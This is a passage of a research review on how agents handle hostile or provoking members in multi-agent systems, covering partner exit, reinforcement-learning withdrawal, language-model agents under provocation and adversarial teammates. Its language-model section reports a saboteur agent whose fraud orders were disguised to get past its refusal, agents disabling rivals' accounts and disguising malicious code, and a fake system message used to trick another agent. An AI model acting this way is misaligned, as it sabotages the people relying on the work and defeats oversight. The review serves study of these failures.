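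When hostile members are rare, however, leaving them protects individuals best but the group least. If only one agent in 1,000 is hostile, nearly every partner it finds is a cooperator. If each victim leaves after one round, the hostile agent takes 3 points from each of ten victims over ten rounds, or 30 in total. If it were stuck with one partner that punished it, that partner would lose about 21 points. By the same calculation, exit increases the total damage whenever defectors make up less than about 7% of the population.

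Defenders of exit reply that these calculations hold the population fixed, whereas agents change their strategies in response to payoffs. The option to leave lets an offender escape punishment, as Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025) accept in *Repeated games with partner choice*, but it also lets the victim punish the offender by leaving. In their simulations of evolving strategies, average cooperation was substantially higher with the option to leave than without it, partly because cooperators ended up paired with each other. This is good evidence about free-riders, but weaker evidence about members that stay hostile however low their payoffs.

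Exit also takes away some of a manipulator's power. In the ordinary repeated game, certain strategies let one player fix a relation between the two players' scores, whatever the other does. Such a player can take too much in some rounds because it makes up the difference in others. Kangas (2026), in *Strategic Exit and Unilateral Control*, proves that this fails if the partner can leave after any round, because the partner may leave before the balancing rounds. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player then cannot impose any relation between the scores alone. At most, it can tie a weighted sum of the scores to the length of the relationship, by cooperating with the same probability in every round. Exit therefore takes this form of control from provokers and also from players that would have used it to keep a partner honest.

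Slower matching could limit the damage done by a provoker that keeps changing partners. Izquierdo and colleagues found that delays in finding a partner do not undermine cooperation in their model, because defectors separate more often and so spend more time waiting. A hostile member may not care about the payoffs it misses, but if it has to wait three rounds for each new partner, it reaches only a quarter as many victims. Victims also lose more by leaving when matching is slow, though they need to search less often.

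Leaving a hostile partner is no protection if a single hostile act can disable the victim before it can leave. The victim can only protect itself by refusing to interact with the hostile agent in the first place, and since the two have never met, it has to learn about that agent from someone else.

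## Whether reinforcement-learning agents learn to withdraw

In the models of leaving described so far, either a designer wrote the rule for when to leave or evolution selected it. A reinforcement-learning agent starts without such a rule and has to learn from its rewards whether leaving is better than staying.

### What would count as learned disengagement

An agent has learned to disengage if another agent provoked it, it could have hit back, and it came to withdraw because doing so earned more reward. A low rate of fighting does not show this, because an agent that never discovered how to fight, or that has no harmful action available, looks just as peaceful.

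An experimenter can separate these cases by checking whether the agent retaliated earlier in training, or by blocking its exit and seeing whether it retaliates. To test whether agents leave because of the payoff, the experimenter can train other agents with a penalty for leaving. If these agents leave just as often when the penalty exceeds the gain, something other than the payoff explains the behaviour.

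### How an agent could learn it

Most of the experiments below use Q-learning. The agent keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward it can expect after taking action a in situation s. It acts, receives a reward r, finds itself in a new situation s′, and corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and γ sets the weight given to later rewards. The "max" term is the agent's estimate for the best action in the new situation. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another.

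In the earlier example, an agent's partner will keep defecting, while 24% of the available partners cooperate. Suppose γ is 0.9. Retaliating earns 1 point. Leaving and cooperating with a stranger earns 3 points 24% of the time and otherwise nothing, an average of 0.72. If all estimates start at zero, the agent therefore first learns to retaliate.

The benefit of leaving arrives later, through the "max" term. Let C be the agent's estimate for being with a cooperator and D its estimate for being with a defector. Leaving looks better than retaliating once

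0.72 + 0.9 × (0.24C + 0.76D) > 1 + 0.9D

which simplifies to C − D > 1.3. The true gap is much larger, since an agent that always retaliates can expect 30 points with a cooperator and 10 with a defector. With a learning rate of 0.1, seven rounds with each kind of partner are enough to pass the threshold. But if the agent spends ten rounds with defectors for every round with a cooperator, D rises faster than C at first, and the agent needs 47 rounds with cooperators and 470 with defectors.

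An agent that rarely meets provokers has little chance to compare ways of responding to them. If it meets provocation once in 1,000 rounds and picks a random action 5% of the time, it makes only about 50 random choices under provocation in a million rounds.

The value of leaving keeps changing because the other agents are also learning. Early in training, nearly all of them may defect, so an agent that leaves one defector meets another. The agent may then learn that leaving is useless shortly before it becomes worthwhile.

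### Choosing partners

*Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019) is an early study of agents that learn whom to deal with. In every round, each agent sees the last move of every other agent, picks a partner and plays the prisoner's dilemma with it once, for payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Each agent has two neural networks trained by Q-learning, one to pick the partner and one to decide whether to cooperate. The agent's only reward is its own score.

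| Training episodes | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Up to about 2,500 | Picked partners poorly and defected |
| 2,500 to 5,000 | Picked partners that had cooperated, mostly to exploit them |
| 5,000 to 15,000 | Learned to defect against defectors, so exploitation fell and cooperation rose |
| After 15,000 | Mostly cooperated |

By episode 10,000, about 90% of the agents chosen as partners had cooperated in their previous game. When the researchers paired agents at random instead, the agents learned to defect and never stopped.

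The agents learned to avoid defectors, but at first only to find easier victims. A preference for peaceful partners is therefore poor evidence that an agent is trying to avoid conflict. The agents also learned to retaliate, since the most common strategy at the end was tit-for-tat.

Agents that punished a defector were then picked less often, because others saw that their last move was a defection. Agents that always cooperated avoided this penalty and earned the most during the third phase, but Anastassacos and colleagues argue that this was possible only because other agents kept the defectors in check.

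An agent in this game can avoid choosing a provoker, but it cannot refuse to play when another agent chooses it. A provoker can choose it repeatedly, and each time it can only cooperate or defect. The game therefore tests avoidance better than it tests withdrawal.

To choose partners well, agents also need information they may not have. In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability* (Leung, Turrini and colleagues, 2026), agents that relied only on their own past dealings cooperated with each other in fewer than 20% of games. The share rose above 40% when both the chosen agent and the one that chose it learned from each meeting. When one randomly selected agent also watched each game and remembered both moves, cooperation exceeded 90% in a population of 30. In a population of 50 it was about 85%, and adding a second observer raised it above 90%.

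### Learning to leave

Experiments in which agents can end a partnership come closer to testing whether they learn to withdraw. Leung and Turrini (2024), in *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, gave 20 agents this option. At the start of each round, an agent sees its partner's last move and stays or leaves. If either leaves, both get a new partner at random from the other free agents. The payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and an episode lasts 20 rounds. An agent whose partner defects can stay and defect, stay and cooperate, or leave.

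Many agents learned, without being told to, to stay with cooperators and leave defectors, a rule known as "out-for-tat". Out-for-tat spread before tit-for-tat did. Leung and Turrini explain that an agent loses nothing by leaving a defector in this game, while punishing one can hurt the punisher too. By episode 100,000, nearly 80% of agents cooperated, and nearly half combined out-for-tat with either tit-for-tat or unconditional cooperation.

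The agents that left defectors and always cooperated are the clearest case of learned disengagement in these experiments. They met defectors throughout training and could have retaliated, but learned to leave instead. The agents that combined leaving with tit-for-tat are harder to classify, because they left a defecting partner but would also defect against a new partner that had just defected against somebody else.

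However, the number of departures is misleading, because late in training most decisions to leave came from agents that always defected. The population also had no hostile member with a fixed policy. Every defector was learning to raise its score, so it had reason to change once its victims started leaving.

Agents in that experiment could see a new partner's last move against somebody else. *Defection at First Sight* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) removed this information, so an agent knew nothing about a new partner until they had played a round. Cooperation still reached about 75%, but only after 5 million episodes.

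Most agents learned to defect in the first round with a new partner, stay even if the partner also defected, and cooperate from then on. They learned to tolerate this first defection, which both sides usually committed, because any new partner would probably open the same way. Many also learned to leave partners that defected in later rounds.

The initial defection also makes exploiting one partner after another less attractive. Two partners that defect once and then cooperate each earn 1 + 19 × 3 = 58 points in an episode. An exploiter that defects again in the second round, when its partner has begun to cooperate, earns 1 + 5 = 6 points before moving on. If it always finds another victim, it earns 60 points in 20 rounds, so one round of initial defection is not quite enough to deter it. Two rounds would be enough, because the exploiter would then earn only 7 points every three rounds.

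When Russell and colleagues let agents use a separate policy for the second round, most did defect twice before cooperating, but overall cooperation was only about 60%. The researchers attribute this to the larger number of possible strategies, which made it harder to tell which ones worked well in the long run. Some of the drop probably comes from the extra round of defection.

Early in training, many agents also learned to exploit a cooperative partner and then leave to escape retaliation. An experiment that counts only departures would not distinguish these agents from agents that leave because they were exploited.

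### Why partners have to differ

*The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) works out when leaving defectors leads selfish learners to cooperate. The agents use policy-gradient learning, which adjusts the probability of each action directly instead of estimating its value. Cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by c and raises its partner's by b. The leaving rule is fixed, and a pair stays together only if both cooperated.

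In an episode of two rounds, an agent that cooperates first has a chance of keeping a cooperative partner, while one that defects always gets a new partner. If Var is the variance of the agents' probabilities of cooperating, this advantage is worth b × Var on average. Cooperation therefore grows only if

b × Var > 2c

Suppose that half the agents cooperate 90% of the time and the other half 10%. A random partner then cooperates 50% of the time. Agents that cooperate in the first round have second-round partners that cooperate 66% of the time, because they keep some of the more cooperative partners. The variance in cooperation probability is 0.16, so b must be more than 12.5 times c. The variance can be at most 0.25, and even then b must exceed 8c. (The paper gives 4c, which does not follow from its own formula.) With longer episodes, b can be smaller relative to c.

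If all agents behave alike, the variance is zero, and an agent that leaves its partner only gets another like it. Variation among agents also helped cooperation emerge in Wolfe and Plotkin's simulations, but those agents varied in how fast they learned.

Agents can also withdraw too much. *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma* (Ashlock, Smucker and colleagues) describes a much older evolutionary simulation in which most populations came to cooperate. But when agents tolerated few defections, or lost little by being alone, some populations ended up with every agent isolated. The researchers called these "wallflower ecologies". Such a population would get a perfect score on a test that rewarded agents only for avoiding conflict.

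### Getting out of the way

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (DeepMind's Open-Ended Learning Team, 2021) also reports conflict avoidance, in agents that moved around a simulated world and were trained on a very wide range of games. Avoidance that emerges during training is promising, but it meets the test only if the same agents could have fought back.

*Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves* (Reddi and Vinnicombe, 2025) illustrates the incentives with a small experiment in which two agents must each reach the opposite side of a 64 × 64 grid. An agent receives a reward for arriving and a small penalty for every step. A collision gives both agents a large penalty and ends the episode.

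The two agents started in symmetrical positions but did not learn to share the work of avoiding each other. The first to discover the reward learned to go straight ahead, and the other learned to step aside or wait. Neither gains by changing its behavior alone, because the agent that yields would cause a collision by going straight, and the agent that goes straight would only lose time by yielding.

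The second agent learned to give way because doing so earned it more reward. But it had no separate way to retaliate, since the only harm it could do was to collide, which hurt both agents equally and allowed no further moves. It therefore learned to avoid an accident more than it learned to refuse a fight. The result also shows that an agent that yields to one that always goes straight takes the longer route every time and never recovers the lost steps.

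*Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior* (Garbus and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar case, in which agents learned to trade by dropping goods and picking up what the other had dropped. They learned to avoid being cheated by their trading partner, but did not always stop a third agent from taking the goods. They also learned to tolerate some theft. The environment gave them no way to punish or fight a thief, so their tolerance cannot have been a choice not to retaliate.

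### Peaceful agents that cannot defend themselves

*Melting Pot* (Leibo and colleagues, 2021), a collection of test games from DeepMind, places trained agents among unfamiliar ones. In the game "Territory: Rooms", each agent starts in a walled room with resources that it can claim for a steady income. Agents can break through the walls, take over a neighbour's territory and disable each other with a beam. All the agents do well if each stays in its own room.

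In one scenario, a single aggressor joins a trained population. Agents that became peaceful and forgot how to defend themselves do badly against it, although their behaviour had looked like restraint while nobody attacked.

Agents can forget how to respond to attacks once their population becomes peaceful. They no longer meet attacks, and training for other situations can overwrite the response, because the same neural network controls their behavior in all of them. The designer therefore has to keep some attackers in the training population, even after the agents have learned to live in peace. Withdrawal would not help much here, since an agent that abandons its room gives up its income.

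### When withdrawal leaves the group poor

Succeeding alone is even harder against a group of attackers. *Fostering Collective Action in Complex Societies Using Community-Based Agents* (Skaggs, Richards and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Junior High Game to study this. Each player starts with a popularity of 100, which represents wealth and power. In each round, players decide how many of their tokens to keep, give to others or use to attack others. Tokens from a more popular player have more effect, and the tokens a player keeps protect it against attack.

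Withdrawing from trade is safe but leaves a player much less popular than it would be if everyone gave. With the researchers' settings, a player that keeps everything and suffers no attack loses 1% of its popularity per round, which leaves it with about 74 after 30 rounds. If all players give everything away evenly, each gains 6% per round and reaches about 570.

The hostile members work as a gang. They keep all their tokens in the first round, which lets them recognise each other, and then jointly attack the weakest outsider. Two such thieves can overpower eight players that fail to coordinate. Skaggs and colleagues tested several versions of the eight players:

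| The eight ordinary players | Their average popularity | Thieves' average popularity |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved without thieves | 15.7 | 146.6 |
| Evolved with thieves | 71.5 | 65.3 |
| Written by hand to retaliate for their friends | 262.4 | 13.2 |
| Handwritten, then evolved with thieves | 19.6 | 125.1 |

Players that evolved alongside thieves learned to hoard their tokens. This protected them, but they ended up only about as popular as a player that keeps everything. The handwritten players did far better by fighting back together, but they lost that ability when they were evolved further. Selection favoured individual success, and a player that defends a friend uses up its own tokens while the whole group benefits.

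In *Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Threats in Mixed-Motive Societies*, Kretchmer and Crandall (2026) tried three remedies: a "fear" mechanism for judging threats, a chat channel, and different training partners. In ordinary training, each agent plays with agents drawn at random from a pool, while in "homogeneous" training it plays with copies of itself. Every training game also included two thieves. The table gives results for agents without the fear mechanism.

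| Training and chat | Tokens kept, with thieves | Popularity, with thieves | Thieves eliminated | Popularity, no thieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, no chat | 81% | 81 | 96% | 123 |
| Random, chat | 80% | 85 | 99% | 119 |
| Homogeneous, no chat | 44% | 149 | 93% | 283 |
| Homogeneous, chat | 34% | 181 | 97% | 265 |

All four groups eliminated nearly all the thieves, so hoarding works as a defence against this gang, but some groups stayed more prosperous than others. Agents trained with copies of themselves kept fewer tokens, traded more and ended up about twice as popular. In a typical game, the thieves ruined two of these agents before the others attacked together and eliminated the gang.

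Training with copies probably works because it changes who benefits from helping. If a mutation makes an agent defend its friends, those friends are copies with the same mutation, so they defend it in return. Among random partners, the agent would often defend others who did not defend it. Chat helped against the thieves, but fear on its own made no significant difference.

These agents learned by evolution, in which successful parameter settings survive and mutate from one generation to the next, so the result may not carry over to agents that learn from their own rewards. They also faced the same scripted gang in training and testing. When Kretchmer and Crandall mixed them with agents tuned to behave like human players, some of the human-like agents grew powerful and then destroyed the trained agents. Trained agents without chat often failed to stop this, and a human-like agent was usually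 too strong to stop by the time it attacked.

### The missing experiment

Reinforcement-learning agents can learn to leave defectors without being told to, at least when defectors are common, leaving carries no penalty and other partners are available. The evidence does not yet cover members that try to provoke a fight. In the partner-selection experiments, the defectors were learners that responded to incentives, and in the navigation and trading experiments, the agents had no separate way to retaliate.

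*Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) nearly gives agents a full choice between retaliating and withdrawing. Agents can give up some of their own score to reduce another agent's, which makes retaliation a separate action from defecting, and they can also choose partners. Direct punishment promoted cooperation more effectively when combined with partner selection and reputation, but this result doesn't show whether an agent would stop punishing once it could avoid the offender.

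The missing experiment would put one hostile member with a fixed policy into a population of learners, rewarding it for lowering their scores or drawing them into fights. The learners would need separate actions for striking back, leaving and ignoring the provoker. The provoker should back down when hit in some runs and persist in others, since an agent that has learned when to disengage should fight the provoker that backs down and leave the one that persists. The experimenters would also vary how much reward the learners lose by leaving and how often the provoker appears.

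After training, researchers would need to block the exit to see whether the agents can still defend themselves, and introduce an unfamiliar provoker after a long peaceful period. They would also need to measure results for the whole population, because when one agent escapes, the provoker may just move on to its neighbour.

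## How language-model agents respond to provocation

A reinforcement-learning agent starts with no particular reaction to provocation, so if it later withdraws, it learned to do so from the rewards it received. A language-model agent already has reactions when it joins a population, because its model learned from human writing, in which people answer insults with insults, jokes, apologies or silence. Developers then trained the model further, usually to be helpful and polite. The deployer's instructions and the conversation so far also shape each reply.

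Instructions and conversations can change an agent's behaviour within minutes, without further learning. In Vaid's experiments, a single sentence in the instructions made many honest agents cheat. A sentence might also make an agent calmer or more aggressive, and an agent may stop feuding simply because somebody cleared its conversation history.

A peaceful reply to provocation can have several causes, including the agent's instructions and its training. Experimenters can check the effect of an instruction by removing it and running the same model again. They can rarely check the effect of training, because outsiders seldom know which behaviour a developer rewarded.

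### A saboteur in a research team

*How Do AI Agents Handle a Traitor in Their Midst?* (2026) describes an experiment with six agents running on OpenAI's gpt-5.1-codex-mini. They shared a workspace and had to write a scientific report on three families of random networks. One agent coordinated the work, one audited it, three ran the simulations and one analysed the results.

One agent, Agent F, was the saboteur. The model refused direct orders to commit fraud, so the experimenter sent F a private briefing that presented five distortions, such as removing outliers on one side only, as strict scientific standards. The briefing also told F to distrust its teammates and to enforce the standards even if the coordinator objected. F received the briefing in six runs, and did no sabotage in five control runs without it.

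When the team noticed a distortion, the coordinator or the auditor always began by objecting. What happened next depended partly on F's job.

| F's job | What F did | How the team responded |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Built the distortions into the analysis | The auditor objected, then approved once F had documented them |
| Simulation lead, one run | Corrupted its own data and refused to fix it | The analyst left the data out, so the study was incomplete |
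| Simulation lead, another run | Corrupted its own data | The coordinator wrote a program to undo F's changes |
| Auditor | Changed the code of all the main simulations | Teammates reversed the changes, but F kept restoring them and the final data were corrupt |

Leaving out F's data is a form of disengagement, since the team carried on without the saboteur's work. But the team lost a third of the study, which F could block just by refusing to cooperate.

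In the run with the coordinator's program, F responded with a program that "corrected" the other agents' results. The coordinator then set up a program that replaced F's whole simulation script whenever it differed from an approved version, and F tried to alter that program too. Two strict tit-for-tat players keep retaliating like this after one mistake. Nobody had told the agents to automate their dispute, but their instructions made it hard to end. The coordinator had to make sure everyone did their job properly, and F had to enforce its standards against objections, so neither could back down without disobeying its instructions.

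Eleven runs can show that these responses are possible but give only a very rough idea of how common they are. The contest between programs occurred in one of the six sabotage runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.4% to 64% for its true rate. A response that never appeared in those six runs could still occur in more than a third of all runs. The evidence linking F's job to the outcome is weaker still, because each job came up in only a few runs. All the runs also used the same model and the same task, as the experimenter points out.

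### When nobody is hostile

Agents can also treat each other as enemies even when none of them is a saboteur. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers gave three copies of the same Claude model control of one piece of software and told each to translate it into a different programming language. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed.

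With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down a rival's work, and disguised malicious code as another agent's. Some agents gave up. In other runs, the agents realised that they had conflicting orders, apologised, removed the malicious code and asked a human to decide.

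The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes per model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, though in some runs one agent locked the others out before agreeing to it. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or never ended. The task was the same for every model, so this difference probably comes from how the models were built and trained.

These truces were possible because none of the agents was trying to do harm. A hostile member could accept a truce, wait for the others to remove their defences and attack again.

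### Victims that complained

In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) rebuilt Akkil and colleagues' simulated town and divided its ten agents, all running on the same Grok model, among three organisations. In one condition, the organisation that hosted the platform let its agents commit crimes and rejected every complaint about them. The agents of the two honest organisations suffered 32 crimes in five runs of two simulated days each.

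Hyland-Wood and colleagues had predicted that these victims would try to strike back. The platform blocked any crime the victims attempted but recorded the attempts. The victims made five attempts against the dishonest organisation's agents, and six in the comparison runs, where the host was honest and no crimes took place. Being attacked without redress therefore did not make them more aggressive.

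Instead, they filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although none succeeded. They could also have proposed removing an offender from the town, but none of them did.

The agents' instructions could explain why the victims complained instead of retaliating. The agents were told that the platform refuses crimes and that the record proves any reported crime. An agent that believed this would see no point in retaliating and would complain instead. The first claim remained true for the victims, and they kept complaining even though the second proved false. They seem to have been following instructions rather than choosing restraint. A better test would let the victims' attacks succeed and omit the promise that complaints work.

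### Partners that never contribute

Free-riders pose a milder problem. The question with them is whether an agent stops helping once its help has become useless. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, using a six-player game in which each player starts with 40 units. In each of ten rounds, a player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, everyone loses their remaining units with a known probability.

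In some games, a model played with five scripted partners that never contributed anything. The model could contribute at most 40 of the 120 units needed, so its best choice was to contribute nothing. This was not yet clear in the first round, because the partners might have started contributing later. After six rounds, the earlier contributions usually ruled out reaching the target. For example, if the model had contributed 2 units each round, the pool held 12. Even if all six players contributed 4 units in each of the last four rounds, they would add only 96, for a total of 108.

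In other games, the five partners always contributed 4 units, so the pool reached the target even if the model contributed nothing. The table shows the average number of units each model contributed per game, over 50 games with each kind of partner.

| Model | Partners pay nothing: before failure was certain | Partners pay nothing: after failure was certain | Partners pay 4: after success was certain |
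|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.7 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.8 | 12.1 | 8.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 19.6 | 11.1 | 16.2 |

No model refused to contribute from the start of any game. Claude Haiku, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna stopped contributing once it had become futile, whereas Qwen3 and Grok kept contributing about 3 units a round. Qwen3 gave more in total to partners that gave nothing (29.9 units) than to partners that gave their fair share (18.1).

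The three models that withdrew also stopped contributing, or nearly stopped, when generous partners had already secured the target. They seem to have reacted more to the futility of further contributions than to their partners' unfairness. Stopping when further contributions cannot affect whether the target is met is not retaliation, because it cannot hurt anyone. A model that stops earlier, while the target is still within reach, may be withdrawing or punishing its partners, and the two cannot be distinguished in this game.

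Adding one statement to the instructions changed some of the models' behaviour far more. Huynh and colleagues also had six copies of a model play together with no risk of loss, so every payment was wasted. With neutral instructions, each Claude Haiku agent paid 18.0 units on average. With an added statement that only the agent's own final payoff mattered, the average fell to 0.3. Gemini's average fell from 19.9 to 1.4, but Grok's fell only from 39.8 to 36.7.

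Asking a model what it would do is a poor way to predict how it will play. In separate questions during other games, Qwen3 agents answered all 90 times that paying nothing and missing the target would earn more on average than paying a fair share and reaching it. These agents still paid 18 of their 40 units.

### Instructions that reduce escalation

If instructions have this much influence, a designer might tell agents to stay calm. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) tried this in a wargame. Eight agents, all running on the small model Mistral-7B, each led a country for 14 simulated days and chose from 27 kinds of action. Each action had a score, from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack.

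The researchers tested three additions to the instructions. One was a 50-word summary of research on escalation. The other two were requests for the agent to write down private thoughts before acting, one about balancing its aims against the risk of an unwanted reaction and one about de-escalation. They also tested a lower "temperature", which makes a model's choice of words less random. They ran each version ten times.

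| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
| Summary of research | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Thoughts about aims and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Thoughts about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |
| Much lower temperature | 3.33 | 48% |

With the de-escalation instruction, posturing fell by more than 40% and violent escalation by more than 80%. There were no nuclear attacks, compared with about six across the ten original runs. Tensions still rose during the game, though more slowly.

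Lowering the temperature worked almost as well, even though it adds nothing about peace to the agent's instructions. Some of the original escalation therefore probably came from random choices rather than considered responses to a rival. The game also began from a neutral situation, with no attack to answer, so it measures a general tendency to escalate better than it measures responses to provocation. Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their aims, so a country that gave in to every demand could have scored well.

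*Reducing Conversational Escalation in Large Language Model Dialogue with Nonviolent Communication Constraints* (Sun, Xu and Li, 2026) found a smaller effect in conversations. Nonviolent communication is a method of settling disputes by describing facts, feelings and needs without blame. The researchers instructed an assistant to use it, for example by acknowledging the user's feelings, not guessing at other people's motives, and asking questions before giving advice. Other language models played users upset about a conflict, and a separate model judged whether each user had become more or less hostile after five exchanges.

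The instructions reduced escalation in all nine pairings of an assistant with a type of user. With the most resistant users, a smaller share of conversations escalated.

| Assistant | Ordinary instructions | Nonviolent communication |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.4% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70.0% | 62.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 83.8% | 76.4% |

Most conversations with these users still escalated. For Llama, most of the improvement came from more conversations staying equally tense. The share that became calmer rose only from 24.4% to 26.6%. The simulated users were mostly angry with a partner, relative or colleague rather than the assistant. The experiment by Sun and colleagues therefore tests how well an assistant calms someone else, which is a different skill from staying calm under attack.

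### Baiting

People attack and bait Grok on the social network X, where anyone can call it into a public conversation. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GROKSET*, collected about 183,000 public conversations with Grok from March to October 2025. In the examples of provocation they read, Grok rarely confronted the user or refused to answer, and usually gave a neutral reply and changed the subject. When one user wanted to see an AI go on a three-day bender and another asked whether Grok could drink, it replied that it had no body and offered to analyse cocktail recipes.

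Grok sometimes copied a hostile user's tone. When one user swore at it and used a slur, Grok answered in equally coarse slang, but it also told the user to calm down and explained the science they had asked about. An automatic filter flagged 366 of Grok's replies (0.09%) as toxic. Many of these followed a hostile message or a request to play a character.

Migliarini and colleagues do not report how often Grok deflected provocation. They found conversations by searching for Grok's replies, so they could have missed cases where Grok did not reply, which would be the clearest form of disengagement. X may have deleted some of the worst replies before the researchers collected them.

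According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025), some deployed models can end a chat with a persistently abusive user as a last resort, but this feature applies to users, not other agents.

There is less evidence about baiting between agents. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026), two agents competed for time on a shared computer. When the first agent would not give up its place, the second occasionally tried to trick it, in one case with a fake system message telling it to cancel its own jobs. The targets generally recognised the trick, answered with remarks such as "Nice try", and did not retaliate. These are isolated examples from a study of a different question.

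### Habit, obedience or learning

The best-supported explanation is that agents follow their instructions, because their behaviour changed when researchers changed the instructions. The wargame, the nonviolent-communication experiment and the payment game without risk all show this directly. The three-organisation town supports it indirectly, since the attacking agent ran on the same model as its victims but its profile contained an instruction to create conflict. Agents that stay calm because of their instructions will do so only while those instructions are in force, and a hostile member may be able to override them with its own message.

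The most likely explanation for Grok's replies to baiting is a trained habit of politeness. Training probably also explains why Mythos 5 agents reached truces far more often than Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 agents. In an earlier wargame that Elbaum and Panter discuss, the model that escalated most was the only one not trained on human ratings of its answers. But that is one model, and it may have differed in other ways. Politeness in conversation also may not carry over to other settings. The Grok agents in the original simulated town were extremely violent, although they ran on a different version of the model.

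None of these experiments demonstrates learned disengagement in the sense used for reinforcement-learning agents. The models that stopped contributing to a hopeless pool come close, since they did so in response to events in the game and without being told to. However, their partners had not attacked them, and they had no separate way to retaliate. The Claude agents that agreed to a truce could retaliate, and often did before the truce, but Anthropic does not report whether training had rewarded making peace.

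Testing language-model agents against a provoker that backs down after a firm response in some runs and persists in others could also help to separate habit from learning. This is the same design as the missing experiment with reinforcement-learning agents. An agent that is polite out of habit would stay calm even in runs where one firm response would stop the provoker for good.

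## Training a team to withstand a hostile member

A team cannot always remove a hostile member or stop interacting with it. For example, a city's other traffic lights have to keep working when one fails or an attacker controls it. Designers of such teams try to prepare the other agents, usually by exposing them to hostile members during training.

### Why agents trained together are fragile

In most team training, all the agents learn at the same time and share one reward. Each adapts to what its teammates do, including their arbitrary habits. Two robots that train together in a corridor may learn to pass on the right, while another pair learns to pass on the left. Each pair does perfectly, but a robot from one pair will collide with a robot from the other.

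*ConventionPlay* (2026) calls such a shared habit a convention, and identifies conventions by pairing agents from different training runs and recording each pair's score. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), agents scored well with the partners they had trained with but poorly with agents from separate runs of the same method. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), however, five separately trained versions of a driving agent did about as well with each other as with copies of themselves.

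Agents also get almost no practice with a teammate that keeps misbehaving. An agent that picks a random action 5% of the time will do so twenty times in a row about once in 10²⁶ attempts. Every agent behaves badly at the start of training, but the team hasn't yet learned a plan that bad behavior could disrupt.

*Coach-assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents* (2022) reports that when one agent lost control and moved at random in StarCraft II, a battle game in which each agent controls one soldier, a teammate also stopped acting sensibly. The team had little reason to learn a second strategy, because attacking was enough to win as long as enough members worked normally.

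### Adversarial policies

Much of the research on this weakness goes back to a study of opponents rather than teammates. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) took simulated robots that had trained on competitive games for at least 680 million steps. They kept each robot's policy fixed and trained a new opponent to beat it, using less than 3% as many training steps.

In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker. The new blocker won 86% of games without ever standing up, while a normal blocker won 47%. It lay on the ground in positions that made the runner fall over without being touched. When Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of its games against the new blocker, although it did worse against a normal one. Blockers that lay limp or moved at random won less than 1% of their games. Strange behaviour alone was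 therefore not enough to beat the runner, so the new blocker must have found specific errors in the runner's policy.

Cooperative teams have similar weaknesses. In *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues altered what one member of a StarCraft II team observed, so that it chose actions that hurt the team. The team's win rate fell from 98.9% to zero. *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that win rates for two standard training methods fell from 100% to below 15% when the agents' observations were wrong.

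In these tests, the attacker needed access to the agents' observations. In *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) instead trained one member to mislead the others through its ordinary actions. The goal was to steer them all into a lasting joint failure, which does more damage than making each err separately. The attack also worked on a group of real robots.

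### Choosing a plan for the worst case

The designer's problem has a simple formal statement. Let π be the team's policy, which tells every member how to act. Suppose member *i* ignores it and follows some other policy σ, and let J(π, *i*, σ) be the total reward that the team can then expect. The team's guaranteed return is

W(π) = the minimum of J(π, *i*, σ) over every member *i* and every policy σ

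and a worst-case designer picks the π with the highest W(π). The order matters here, because the team commits to its policy first and the hostile member then picks the most harmful response. For a fixed team, finding that response is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem in which the honest members are part of the environment.

Suppose a team can choose between a joint plan, which scores 10 points if everyone is honest and 0 otherwise, and a fallback, which scores 6 either way. A designer who maximizes the worst-case score always chooses the fallback, because it guarantees 6 points while the joint plan guarantees 0. This loses 4 points whenever everyone is honest.

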